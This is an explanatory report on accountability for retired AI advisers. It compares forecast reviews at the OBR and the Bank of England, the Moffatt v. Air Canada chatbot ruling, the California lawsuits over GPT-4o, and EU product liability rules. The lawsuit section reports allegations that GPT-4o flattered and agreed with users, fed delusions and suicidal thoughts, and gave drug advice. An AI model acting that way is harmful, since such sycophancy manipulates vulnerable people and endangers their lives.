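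The evaluation also reports that outside forecasts were more accurate than the office's in some respects in March 2023, when the energy shock had already happened. The OBR expected inflation of 0.9 per cent in 2024, while the average outside forecast was 2.4 per cent and the actual figure was 2.5 per cent. Outside forecasters were also closer on economic growth, though they missed the rise in borrowing by about as much. The office suggests that forecast timing and energy price assumptions may explain part of the difference on inflation.

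The office also used its errors to change later forecasts. In March 2022 it had assumed that knock-on effects, such as workers winning higher wages, would add 25 per cent to the direct effect of energy prices on inflation. An evaluation in 2023 concluded that the figure was closer to 50 per cent, and the office changed its assumption and later its wage equations. When conflict in the Middle East raised energy prices again in 2026, the office could apply this documented lesson in its next forecast, whether or not the staff from 2022 were still there.

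### An office that assesses itself

The OBR decides how to carry out these assessments, so it can make choices that favour it. The 2026 report's five-year comparison concentrates on the July 2020 scenario rather than the last official forecast before it, from March 2020. The OBR argues that readers would learn little from the March forecast because it predated any real understanding of the pandemic. That is reasonable, and the OBR included the March comparison in supplementary tables, but an outside examiner might have given it more prominence.

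The office's critics also have to rely partly on its own answer to their objections. The think tank the New Economics Foundation and some academics argued that the office had underestimated how much the government's October 2024 budget would stimulate the economy. The office had forecast growth of 2 per cent for 2025, but the economy grew by 1.4 per cent. Because growth was weaker than forecast, the office concluded that it probably hadn't underestimated the stimulus. One year's growth is weak evidence, however, because American trade policy, energy prices and a shutdown at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover may all have affected it. The office acknowledged that it couldn't identify the cause with confidence without knowing how the economy would have grown under a different budget.

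Later decisions make it harder still to judge whether the advice was good. The OBR's March 2023 borrowing forecast assumed the government would keep to its announced policies, but ministers then cut payroll taxes and raised spending. The law also forbids the OBR to consider the effects of alternative policies, so Parliament can learn from an evaluation why borrowing was higher than expected, but not whether a different policy would have worked better.

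The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, reviews its own forecasting record. It compares its errors with those of the White House and private forecasters, which helps readers distinguish poor forecasting from a year that nobody predicted well. CBO's cost estimates for individual bills are harder to check. Many bills never become law, so there is no result to compare with the estimate. Even after a bill passes, budget records may not show how much it changed spending.

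Outside bodies can choose to challenge an office's account of its own performance. An external review of the OBR in 2025 recommended that it make more use of scenarios. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what assessment the government had made of the OBR's accuracy. The minister pointed to the OBR's own annual evaluations in a reply republished in Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026).

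The penalties for an inaccurate forecast are also mild. Having to explain an error may embarrass the office and affect reappointments, but it doesn't lead to an automatic fine or dismissal. Richard Hughes, the previous chair, resigned in December 2025 over the accidental early release of the office's budget forecast, not over a forecasting error. Mild penalties do, however, give forecasters less reason to be overly cautious.

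### How the Bank of England answered for an ageing model

The Bank of England's experience is closer to the replacement of an AI model, because the Bank had to answer for a forecasting model that had aged badly. The Bank sets interest rates to keep inflation near 2 per cent, and it publishes forecasts to explain its decisions. Since the end of 2011 it has used a model called COMPASS, a set of equations describing how households and firms respond to changes in the economy. *The BoE's forecasting platform* (Burgess and colleagues, 2013) describes the model in full and explains how it was estimated.

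UK inflation reached 11.1 per cent in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. In July 2023 the Bank's governing board, the Court of Directors, asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), found "significant shortcomings" in COMPASS, the Bank's main forecasting model. The model had no detailed energy or financial sector, and it assumed that people always expected inflation to return to 2 per cent in the long run. As a result, it tended to predict too fast a fall in inflation.

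Bank staff had worked around these faults for years by using other models and adding their own judgments, until they no longer used COMPASS even to predict how a change in interest rates would affect the economy. Each new forecast started from the previous one, and staff usually added their new judgments to the old ones. Bernanke warned that this practice could hide deeper problems in the models. The complicated system also made it harder for staff to learn from their errors, partly because they spent so much time producing the next forecast.

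Although the Bank had lasted, it had not always learned from its own record, and staff turnover made learning harder. In a survey of Bank staff, those in areas that contributed to the forecast had spent an average of about three years in their current roles. Bernanke thought this seemed low and noted that specialists at other major central banks often had decades of experience. Many staff believed that changing jobs was the best way to win promotion, which gave them a reason to leave the subjects they knew.

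Bernanke did not put all the blame on the Bank, because its forecasts had deteriorated about as much as those of other central banks and he thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable. He still recommended that the Bank replace COMPASS or at least thoroughly revamp it. He also wanted staff to identify significant errors and their causes, especially when unexpected changes in energy prices or interest rates couldn't explain the errors.

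The Bank had to respond even though some of the people who built COMPASS had moved elsewhere. The Courier reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, promised action on all of the recommendations. The Bank has since revised the model instead of replacing it. *Decompositions, forecasts and scenarios from an estimated DSGE model for the UK economy* (Albuquerque, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version, built on COMPASS, that mainly adds an energy sector. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report*, published in January 2026, still names COMPASS as the central framework for its forecasts beyond the next few months.

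For that evaluation, the Bank ran the updated model on data from the time of each past forecast, going back to 2015. The model's inflation predictions one year ahead were about as accurate as the Bank's published forecasts. Two and three years ahead, its typical errors were about 10 per cent smaller, which the Bank called broadly similar performance. This is a better use of a successor model than asking it an old question without controlling what information it has. The new model still has somewhat of an advantage, because staff improved its treatment of energy after seeing what happened in 2022.

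*Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the methods behind the evaluation, and the Bank published the code and data so that outsiders could check its work. Some of the results were unflattering. The typical error in year-ahead inflation forecasts rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25. For current-quarter unemployment, a simple model that used only past unemployment had errors less than a third as large as the Bank's. The Bank's errors were larger partly because the government kept changing the end date of its pandemic job support scheme.

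The Bank of England found that energy prices and other global factors could explain most of the error at the peak of inflation, but not why inflation stayed high for so long. It plans further work on wages and on what people expect inflation to be. The review led to changes in the model and a new system for checking it, but it is too early to tell whether the revised forecasts are better.

The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates by vote, used to present the forecast as its "best collective judgement". It now presents it as a projection that a majority of members considers a reasonable baseline. The committee may now be more honest about uncertainty, but the change also makes it easier for individual members to say that an inaccurate forecast was never quite their own view. Each member still has a personal vote and has to defend it before parliamentary committees.

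### When officials leave and agencies close

Under Rule 25(d) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawsuit against a public officer in an official capacity continues if the officer dies, resigns or otherwise leaves office. The successor automatically replaces the officer in the case, even if the successor had nothing to do with the original decision. The rule prevents a department from escaping a case by changing the person in charge. It doesn't transfer personal blame or claims against the former officer as an individual.

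A new official who inherits a lawsuit also inherits the department's files, staff and budget, but an AI model doesn't gain any of these by being named the successor to an older model.

Accountability is harder to maintain when a whole agency closes. In 2021, the UK government abolished Public Health England, which was responsible for much of the country's early testing and tracing of Covid-19 infections. The new UK Health Security Agency took over its work on infectious diseases, while responsibility for improving the public's health passed mainly to the health department and the National Health Service. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry began its work in 2022, after these changes.

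Legal responsibility could still be traced after this reorganisation because Public Health England's parent department survived. The agency had been an executive agency, which in the UK is part of a government department and has no separate legal identity. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, the chair of an inquiry can require people, including those who have left government, to give evidence and produce documents in their possession or control. An agency's closure therefore doesn't stop an inquiry from seeking its files or evidence from its former managers.

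Closing an agency can still do damage, because splitting its work among several bodies can leave each with part of the files and nobody who understands the whole. A former manager can explain an old decision but no longer has the authority to correct the procedure behind it, and the new bodies that do have it may regard the failure as someone else's. An inquiry can reconstruct what happened, but only if somebody keeps the documents and pays for the search.

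### What an AI adviser to a legislature would need

An AI adviser could have similar continuity if a lasting public body had a duty to review its advice. The legislature's own research service would suit this role better than the developer, because it would know which advice became law and could collect the results. It would have to review advice from every version the legislature had used, including retired ones. It would also need a separate budget for this work, or urgent new questions would crowd out the old ones, as they did at the Bank.

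The research service would need to save the question, the documents the model received, its dated version name and its answer. The OBR has to state its main assumptions and risks with each forecast, and a legislature could require the same of AI advice before relying on it. The advice would also need to include checkable predictions. A recommended pension rate, for example, is hard to assess by itself, but if the advice also predicts how many people will postpone their pensions each year, reviewers can check that prediction after twelve months.

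Reviewers could then separate faults in the advice from the effects of later laws, economic surprises and revised statistics. To investigate those faults, they would need access to the old version or its test results. That would require a right to information from the developer, similar to the OBR's right to information from government departments. A legislature could put that right in its contract, but the contract would have to stay in force after the model is retired.

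The legislature would still have to act as a forum. A committee could hold a yearly hearing where the research service explains the errors and the developer answers questions about its models, and the committee could end the contract if the answers are poor. The OBR reviews a few forecasts a year, but staff might ask a model thousands of questions, so the committee couldn't examine everything and would have to start with the advice that ended up in law.

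## Two chatbots in court after their advice: Air Canada and GPT-4o

A legislature can arrange in advance for someone to review the advice it receives, but most people who ask a chatbot for advice have no such arrangement. If the advice harms them, their usual remedy is to sue. In 2024 a Canadian traveller won a small claim against Air Canada, a deployer, because the airline's chatbot had misstated the rule for a discounted fare. In California, bereaved families and former users are suing OpenAI, a developer, over GPT-4o, which they blame for deaths and mental illness. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but the lawsuits continue.

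### A discount that the airline did not offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page on bereavement travel where Air Canada stated that it did not accept claims after the trip.

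Moffatt paid full price for flights in both directions, applied for the refund on 17 November and spent the winter exchanging emails with the airline. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides couldn't agree on a refund, so Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal ruled on 14 February 2024, 15 months after the chatbot gave its answer. The median lifespan of a model version in Siddiqui's census was only slightly longer.

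In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Many retellings attribute his wording to the airline. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether a customer read it on an ordinary page or in a chat window.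 The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that it had given no reason why customers should trust one part of its site more than another.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. On the tribunal's own figures, the damages should have been $670.88. Rivers made a $10 mistake in adding up what Moffatt had paid and another in working out one of the cheaper fares, and both reduced the award. Readers can still find these errors because he showed his working. He never learned how the chatbot had arrived at its answer, because Air Canada provided no information about what kind of system it was.

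### Deciding the claim without examining the chatbot

Rivers didn't need to know this to decide the case, because the screenshot showed what the chatbot had written, the linked page showed that it was wrong, and neither side suggested that an employee had typed it. Moffatt could have won on the same evidence even if Air Canada had already withdrawn the chatbot.

The Museum of Failure's *Air Canada Chatbot* dates the chatbot's withdrawal to April 2024, which would mean it was still in service when Air Canada lost the case two months earlier. That date is unconfirmed.

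Air Canada relied on terms in its contract with passengers but didn't produce them, so Rivers rejected that defence. It also denied Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare without offering another. Rivers drew an adverse inference, meaning he assumed the airline had withheld evidence because it would not have helped its case.

A court could apply similar reasoning to a developer that holds the only copy of a retired version and refuses to let an expert test it. However, a tribunal draws this inference only when a party gives no good explanation for failing to produce relevant evidence. A developer that deleted the version on a published schedule, before anyone complained, would have a better explanation than Air Canada did.

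The ruling is a weak precedent for language models. It doesn't bind other courts, according to CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability*. The chatbot also probably wasn't a language model. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* reported that, according to an airline spokesperson, Air Canada had developed it before generative AI became available. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

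With a pre-programmed tool, the company's carelessness is fairly easy to identify, because somebody wrote or approved the wrong sentence. An airline that had bought a language model could argue that it chose a reputable developer and tested the model properly. It might also bring the developer into the case and try to pass on the cost. Meghan Bridges, a lawyer interviewed by National Magazine, thought the big unanswered question was whether an AI developer owes a duty of care to a consumer it has no contract with. Moffatt's case didn't raise that question because the airline was the only defendant.

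### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

People who use ChatGPT deal with OpenAI directly, so no deployer stands between them and the developer. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep people talking by flattering them, agreeing with them and imitating human empathy. In some users, they claim, this encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility, and the allegations remain unproven. The main events so far are these:

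- OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.
- The first eight lawsuits concern harm that the plaintiffs date to April 2025 or later, according to the petition published with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026).
- OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and briefly withdrew GPT-4o, then restored it for paying subscribers. On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, filed the first of the eight suits.
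- On 6 November 2025 lawyers filed the other seven. Four concerned people who had died and three concerned users who had survived.
- OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The next day, a San Francisco judge heard a request to coordinate the lawsuits, which he granted on 3 February.
- OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Customers could still reach it through the API.

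The first suit therefore came about 15 months after the model's release and almost six months before its removal from ChatGPT. In Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026), lawyers for many of the plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had added basic safety measures only after their clients spoke out. If so, the threat of judgment changed how OpenAI ran the model but came too late to influence its design. The plaintiffs say competition mattered more at that stage, because OpenAI skipped safety tests to keep up with rivals such as Google.

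Under coordination, one judge manages the evidence and legal arguments that the cases share, but each case can still have its own trial. The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431, and the February order covers 12 lawsuits from four counties. The plaintiffs' lawyers counted 13, probably because they included a case that the judge left out for lack of proper notice. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) counted ten in an initial batch. OpenAI supported coordination. Raine's parents and First County Bank, the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate, opposed it.

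The conversations at issue were between ChatGPT and Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself in August 2025. The bank alleges that the chatbot had fed his delusions about her. Most of the other plaintiffs are surviving users or the parents or spouses of users who died.

They rely on several legal theories, which require different kinds of proof:

- Under strict liability for a design defect, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, only that the product's design was defective and caused the harm. One test is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. Raine's parents use this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). California courts can also weigh the design's risks against its benefits. Once a plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer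 then has to justify the design.
- A claim for failure to warn concerns what the company told customers about risks that it knew of or should have known of.
- Negligence concerns the company's conduct, such as whether it tested the model with reasonable care before releasing it.

Most of the first eight suits also claim wrongful death, and all allege unfair business practices. Four allege that OpenAI failed to meet the standard of care set by a California law against assisting suicide.

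### OpenAI's defences

Strict liability applies to products, and OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the courts agree with OpenAI, the plaintiffs could lose their strict liability claims and have to prove negligence instead. A federal judge in Florida considered a similar argument in 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over another company's chatbot, and treated the chatbot as a product for the plaintiff's complaints about specific design features. The case settled before any ruling on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, so nobody knows whether those complaints would have succeeded.

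AI companies can also argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects what their chatbots write as free speech. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to accept that argument so early in the case. Companies could also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that shields online services from claims over content supplied by others. To avoid this defence, plaintiffs tend to sue over design features, such as ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, rather than over particular sentences.

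OpenAI also disputes what caused the harm. In Raine's case, it argued that his misuse or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT at least partly caused any harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. This could become the hardest issue at trial, because people who become suicidal or delusional often have several problems at once, and a jury would have to decide how much difference the chatbot made. Moffatt didn't have this difficulty, because the chatbot's answer was the only reason to expect a refund after the trip.

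In lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court in November 2026 to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

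As of early December 2026, no published ruling in the California cases appears to have decided whether GPT-4o was defective. The February order addressed only how the courts should manage the cases, and it put them on hold until a judge was assigned to run them.

### Finding out which version replied

The lawsuits over GPT-4o continued after its retirement because they concern injuries that had already happened, and the company that supplied the model still exists. But retirement can make the plaintiffs' case harder to prove.

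In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who had died of an accidental overdose a year earlier, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's advice about drugs. A company spokesperson responded that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that was no longer available, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). That response doesn't answer a claim about events in 2025, though it may reassure current users. The parents' experts also can't simply put Nelson's questions to the same version, because it is no longer available.

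The plaintiffs therefore need the chat logs. A family with access to the user's account may already have them, but Adams's executor needs logs of someone else's conversations. Courts can order OpenAI to hand over such logs. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the company to give a woman's lawyers copies of her ex-boyfriend's logs. She had sued because she feared he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her.

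Logs show what the chatbot wrote, as Moffatt's screenshot did, but the plaintiffs need OpenAI's internal tests and messages to show how a differently designed model would have replied, or what the company knew about the risk. The seven suits from November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too eager to please, according to The Independent's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*. If OpenAI kept the test results, they could show how the model behaved in 2024 even once nobody can run it.

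The lawyers who asked for coordination expected to question at least 20 company staff and 15 experts and to collect terabytes of electronic records. A legislature investigating one bad pension rate probably could not afford a similar effort. The families can share these costs because many people allege the same kind of harm from the same model.

Those lawyers also told the court that all eight cases involved the same version of ChatGPT. That is doubtful, because "GPT-4o" is the name of several versions. OpenAI changed the version in ChatGPT over time, and it reversed one update, in April 2025, within days. The two fixed versions still available through the API date from 2024, months before the harm in these cases. An expert who tests them now may be testing different weights from the ones Raine or Nelson used.

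An expert would need more than the right weights to reproduce one of ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT adds its own instructions to each conversation and can draw on what it has stored about the user. The plaintiffs claim that this memory helped to make some people dependent on ChatGPT. The expert would have to know which weights were in service that day and have the instructions, settings and stored memories. OpenAI is the only party likely to have most of this information.

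One plaintiff, Allan Brooks of Ontario, says that ChatGPT was a useful tool for more than two years and then changed without warning, manipulating him and drawing him into delusions. OpenAI might have changed the model, or changed its settings while keeping the same weights. Brooks might also have begun a different kind of conversation, and the model adapted to it. His logs would help to date the change, but explaining it would require OpenAI's records of what it was running at the time.

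In a newer case, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, which in hindsight they find worrying from January onwards, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT partway through that period. If more than one version replied to him, the family's lawyers will have to match each reply to the version that wrote it before they can say which design was at fault.

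Nelson's parents may have unusually good evidence that two versions of ChatGPT behaved differently. They allege that it at first refused to advise him on drug use and warned him of the risks, but began answering after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o. If the logs confirm this, they show how both versions responded to the same user. That would suggest OpenAI already knew how to build a more cautious model, although the comparison wouldn't be controlled, because his wording and the information stored about him may also have changed.

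### Whether replacing a model counts as evidence against it

Jurors who hear that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o might conclude that it was dangerous. Tech Justice Law Project similarly argued that it was no coincidence that OpenAI announced the removal a day before the coordination hearing. The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI removed several other models from ChatGPT at the same time, including GPT-4.1, and developers routinely retire models that nobody has complained about.

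Courts also have reason to be careful with such evidence because companies might put off repairs if juries could treat every repair as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence therefore restricts evidence that, after an injury, a company took measures that would have made the injury less likely. A plaintiff can't use this evidence to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning, but can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

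California's equivalent, section 1151 of the Evidence Code, excludes later measures as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct" but does not mention defects. The state's Supreme Court considered that omission in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The plaintiff was in a crash in a Scout, an off-road vehicle, and blamed its aluminium gearbox. International Harvester later switched to iron, a stronger material, and the court held that the jury could hear about the change.

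The court reasoned that a company can be strictly liable without culpable conduct, so section 1151 didn't apply. It also doubted that a mass producer would leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a repair out of one trial.

| What the plaintiff wants the later change to prove | Federal Rule 407 | California section 1151 after *Ault* |
|---|---|---|
| The company was negligent | Not allowed | Not allowed |
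| The design was defective, under strict liability | Not allowed | Allowed |
| A safer design was feasible, where the company disputes it | Allowed | Allowed |

Courts could apply both rules to the same conversations in the lawsuits over the deaths of Adams and Soelberg. Adams's executor is suing in state court, and Soelberg's estate in federal court. In April 2026, US District Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal suit merely because the state suit existed, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He noted that a model might encourage harm to others without encouraging self-harm in the same way, so one case wouldn't necessarily settle the other.

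If both cases went to trial on strict liability claims, Adams's lawyers could offer the removal of GPT-4o as evidence that its design was defective. Soelberg's lawyers probably couldn't, because federal courts generally apply their own rules of evidence even when state law governs the claim. If Adams's lawyers also alleged negligence, the judge might have to tell jurors to consider the removal only for the strict liability claim.

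The argument in *Ault* about incentives applies well to AI developers. They replace models every year or two to compete with one another, and they would hardly stop because of what a plaintiff might later tell a jury. But because replacement is so routine, it is weak evidence about the old model's safety. International Harvester changed the material of only the part in dispute, whereas a new model differs from the old one in thousands of ways, most of them unrelated to suicidal users. California judges can exclude evidence that would mislead a jury more than inform it, and OpenAI could ask them to do so here.

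A narrower change, such as retraining a model specifically to stop it from agreeing with delusional users, would be more persuasive because it would bear directly on whether OpenAI could have done so earlier. Both rules cover only measures taken after the injury, so plaintiffs can also rely on anything OpenAI did before it. That includes the more cautious replies that Nelson allegedly received before GPT-4o. It would also include the release of GPT-5, for anyone harmed by GPT-4o after OpenAI restored that model for subscribers.

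These rules could also discourage developers from recording why a model failed. Such a record helps engineers avoid repeating the failure, but it may also help the next plaintiff, because many courts protect the repair itself but not the investigation that led to it. A cautious company lawyer might therefore prefer engineers to fix the problem in the next version without writing down what was wrong with the last one.

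### The defence that the AI acted by itself

A California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out the argument that Rivers found remarkable. When a plaintiff claims that an AI system caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore applies to OpenAI as the developer of GPT-4o, and would apply to an airline that deployed a chatbot as Air Canada did.

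Nelson's parents cite the law in their lawsuit. Their lawyers argue that once plaintiffs prove that a company's AI product harmed them, the company is liable, however independently the product behaved. But AB 316 only removes one defence. Plaintiffs still have to establish liability on another ground, such as negligence or a defective design, and defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly to blame. AB 316 also wouldn't bar OpenAI's misuse argument in Raine's case, because OpenAI is blaming the user rather than the model.

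It is also unclear whether AB 316 covers older events. Nelson died in May 2025, more than seven months before the law took effect, and the first eight lawsuits concern harm from the same year. A court might apply the law to any trial held after it took effect, or only to harm that occurred after that date.

This modestly reduces Thompson's problem of many hands. Nobody in California can claim that the machine is the responsible party, but deployers and developers can still blame each other.

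### Why the pension committee would find it harder to sue

Moffatt knew about the chatbot's mistake within three months. The first eight lawsuits over GPT-4o came within about seven months of the alleged harm, and Nelson's parents sued a year after his death. In each case, the plaintiffs could name the person harmed and identify the conversations they blamed. The pension committee would not discover for five years that 7 per cent was too high, and every taxpayer and pensioner in the fund would share the cost. No individual could easily prove how much they had lost through the use of 7 per cent rather than 5.

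The type of loss also affects which claims are available. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings, holding that the state's product liability law requires a physical injury, according to Mondaq. California also generally doesn't allow strict liability claims for purely financial losses. A pension fund that has overpaid has suffered no physical injury, so the strict liability claims central to the GPT-4o cases would be of little use to it. It would have to rely on its contract with the developer or on a claim like Moffatt's.

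The chatbot Moffatt used misstated an existing rule that anyone could look up. When GPT-4o recommended 7 per cent, no correct figure was available, because the result depended on who would postpone their pensions. The committee would have to show that the advice was careless at the time, which is harder than showing that it turned out badly. Rivers thought it reasonable for a grieving customer to trust an airline's website without checking it, but a court would probably expect more from a legislature that could have hired an actuary.

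A screenshot of the 7 per cent would be much less useful than Moffatt's, because it couldn't show whether the model usually ignored the healthier people likely to postpone. Legal deadlines could also stop the committee's lawyers, since California normally gives people two years to sue over an injury or a death. Courts sometimes start counting only when a plaintiff could have discovered the harm, but evidence may be lost over a decade even if the plaintiff can still sue.

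Public officials are better placed to act on harm spread across many people. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states accuse the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Consumer protection laws often let a state sue over a misleading claim without tracing each person's loss. If a developer advertised its model as reliable on pensions when its own tests showed otherwise, an attorney general might have a case. If the developer had marketed the model honestly and its recommendation of 7 per cent simply turned out to be wrong,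 the state would have a much weaker case.

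## European liability and record-keeping rules for withdrawn AI systems

American courts have not settled whether ChatGPT is a product, but the European Union's new compensation rules treat software as a product even if customers can only reach it over the internet. A separate law, the AI Act, requires companies to keep records about AI systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Someone injured by a retired system's advice may need to rely on both laws, but neither requires anyone to keep the system in working order.

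### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive from 1985. It entitles people harmed by a defective product to compensation from the manufacturer, without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The rules cover products that companies first supply or use commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which left products from that day under neither directive until the EU corrected it in May 2026.

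Models on the EU market before then stay under the 1985 rules, whose definition of a product made it unclear how far they covered software. An older model could still come under the new rules if its developer changed it enough for the law to treat it as a new product.

According to the directive's recitals, which help courts interpret its articles, software is a product however it is supplied, including through the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a service would therefore be a weak defence in Europe. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

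The directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. However, a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice under the chat window that the AI may make mistakes wouldn't by itself protect a developer from liability. A contract can't limit what the injured person recovers, though companies can still agree on how to divide the compensation among themselves.

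### When a newer version replaces an older one

Under the directive, a court can't find a product defective solely because a better one, or an update, came out later. This protects developers less than the American federal rule on later repairs, because a European court can still consider the replacement alongside other evidence. It can also consider a safety recall, though a recall doesn't create a presumption of defect. An emergency withdrawal of a model could therefore count against its developer.

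Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they released the product. Software developers often can't use this defence, because the directive treats a product as within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can update it. A developer with that control remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by the lack of updates needed for safety. But it has no general duty to issue updates. An update also can't correct advice that a customer has already acted on.

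Control also affects the development risk defence. A manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. For a product still in the manufacturer's control, the relevant time extends beyond release. If researchers publish a test that exposes a fault while the developer is still running the model, the developer can hardly rely on what people knew at launch. Retiring a hosted model probably ends the developer's control, so a discovery after that wouldn't defeat the defence.

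Large changes restart the legal clock. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is "substantial" if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

A software update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification. The law then treats the modified system as a new product with its own ten-year limit on claims. Smaller updates leave the original limit unchanged. If a developer redirects an alias such as "chat-latest" to another model, a court might treat the switch as a substantial modification or the new model as a different product. In either case, the limit for an answer given before the switch should run from the release of the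 version that gave it.

An outside company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it into service becomes its manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the damage came from a part it didn't affect. A company that fitted new brakes to a car could feasibly prove this, but one that fine-tuned a language model would struggle to show which behaviour it left unchanged. If it used the developer's own fine-tuning service, it could argue that the change stayed within the developer's control because the developer had consented to it.

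### Proving a defect without the old system

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

A defendant may have to compile or classify the evidence it already holds into a new document, which could help a family faced with thousands of test files. It is less clear whether a court could order a developer to run an archived model on new questions, because that would produce new evidence rather than organise existing evidence. The developer would probably also object to the cost.

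If a defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. Under the European Union's recitals, a product breaks such a rule if it lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. A manufacturer whose system never recorded its decisions could therefore be at a disadvantage in court, but one that recorded them and lawfully deleted the logs has broken no such rule. It could also argue that it can't disclose evidence it no longer has.

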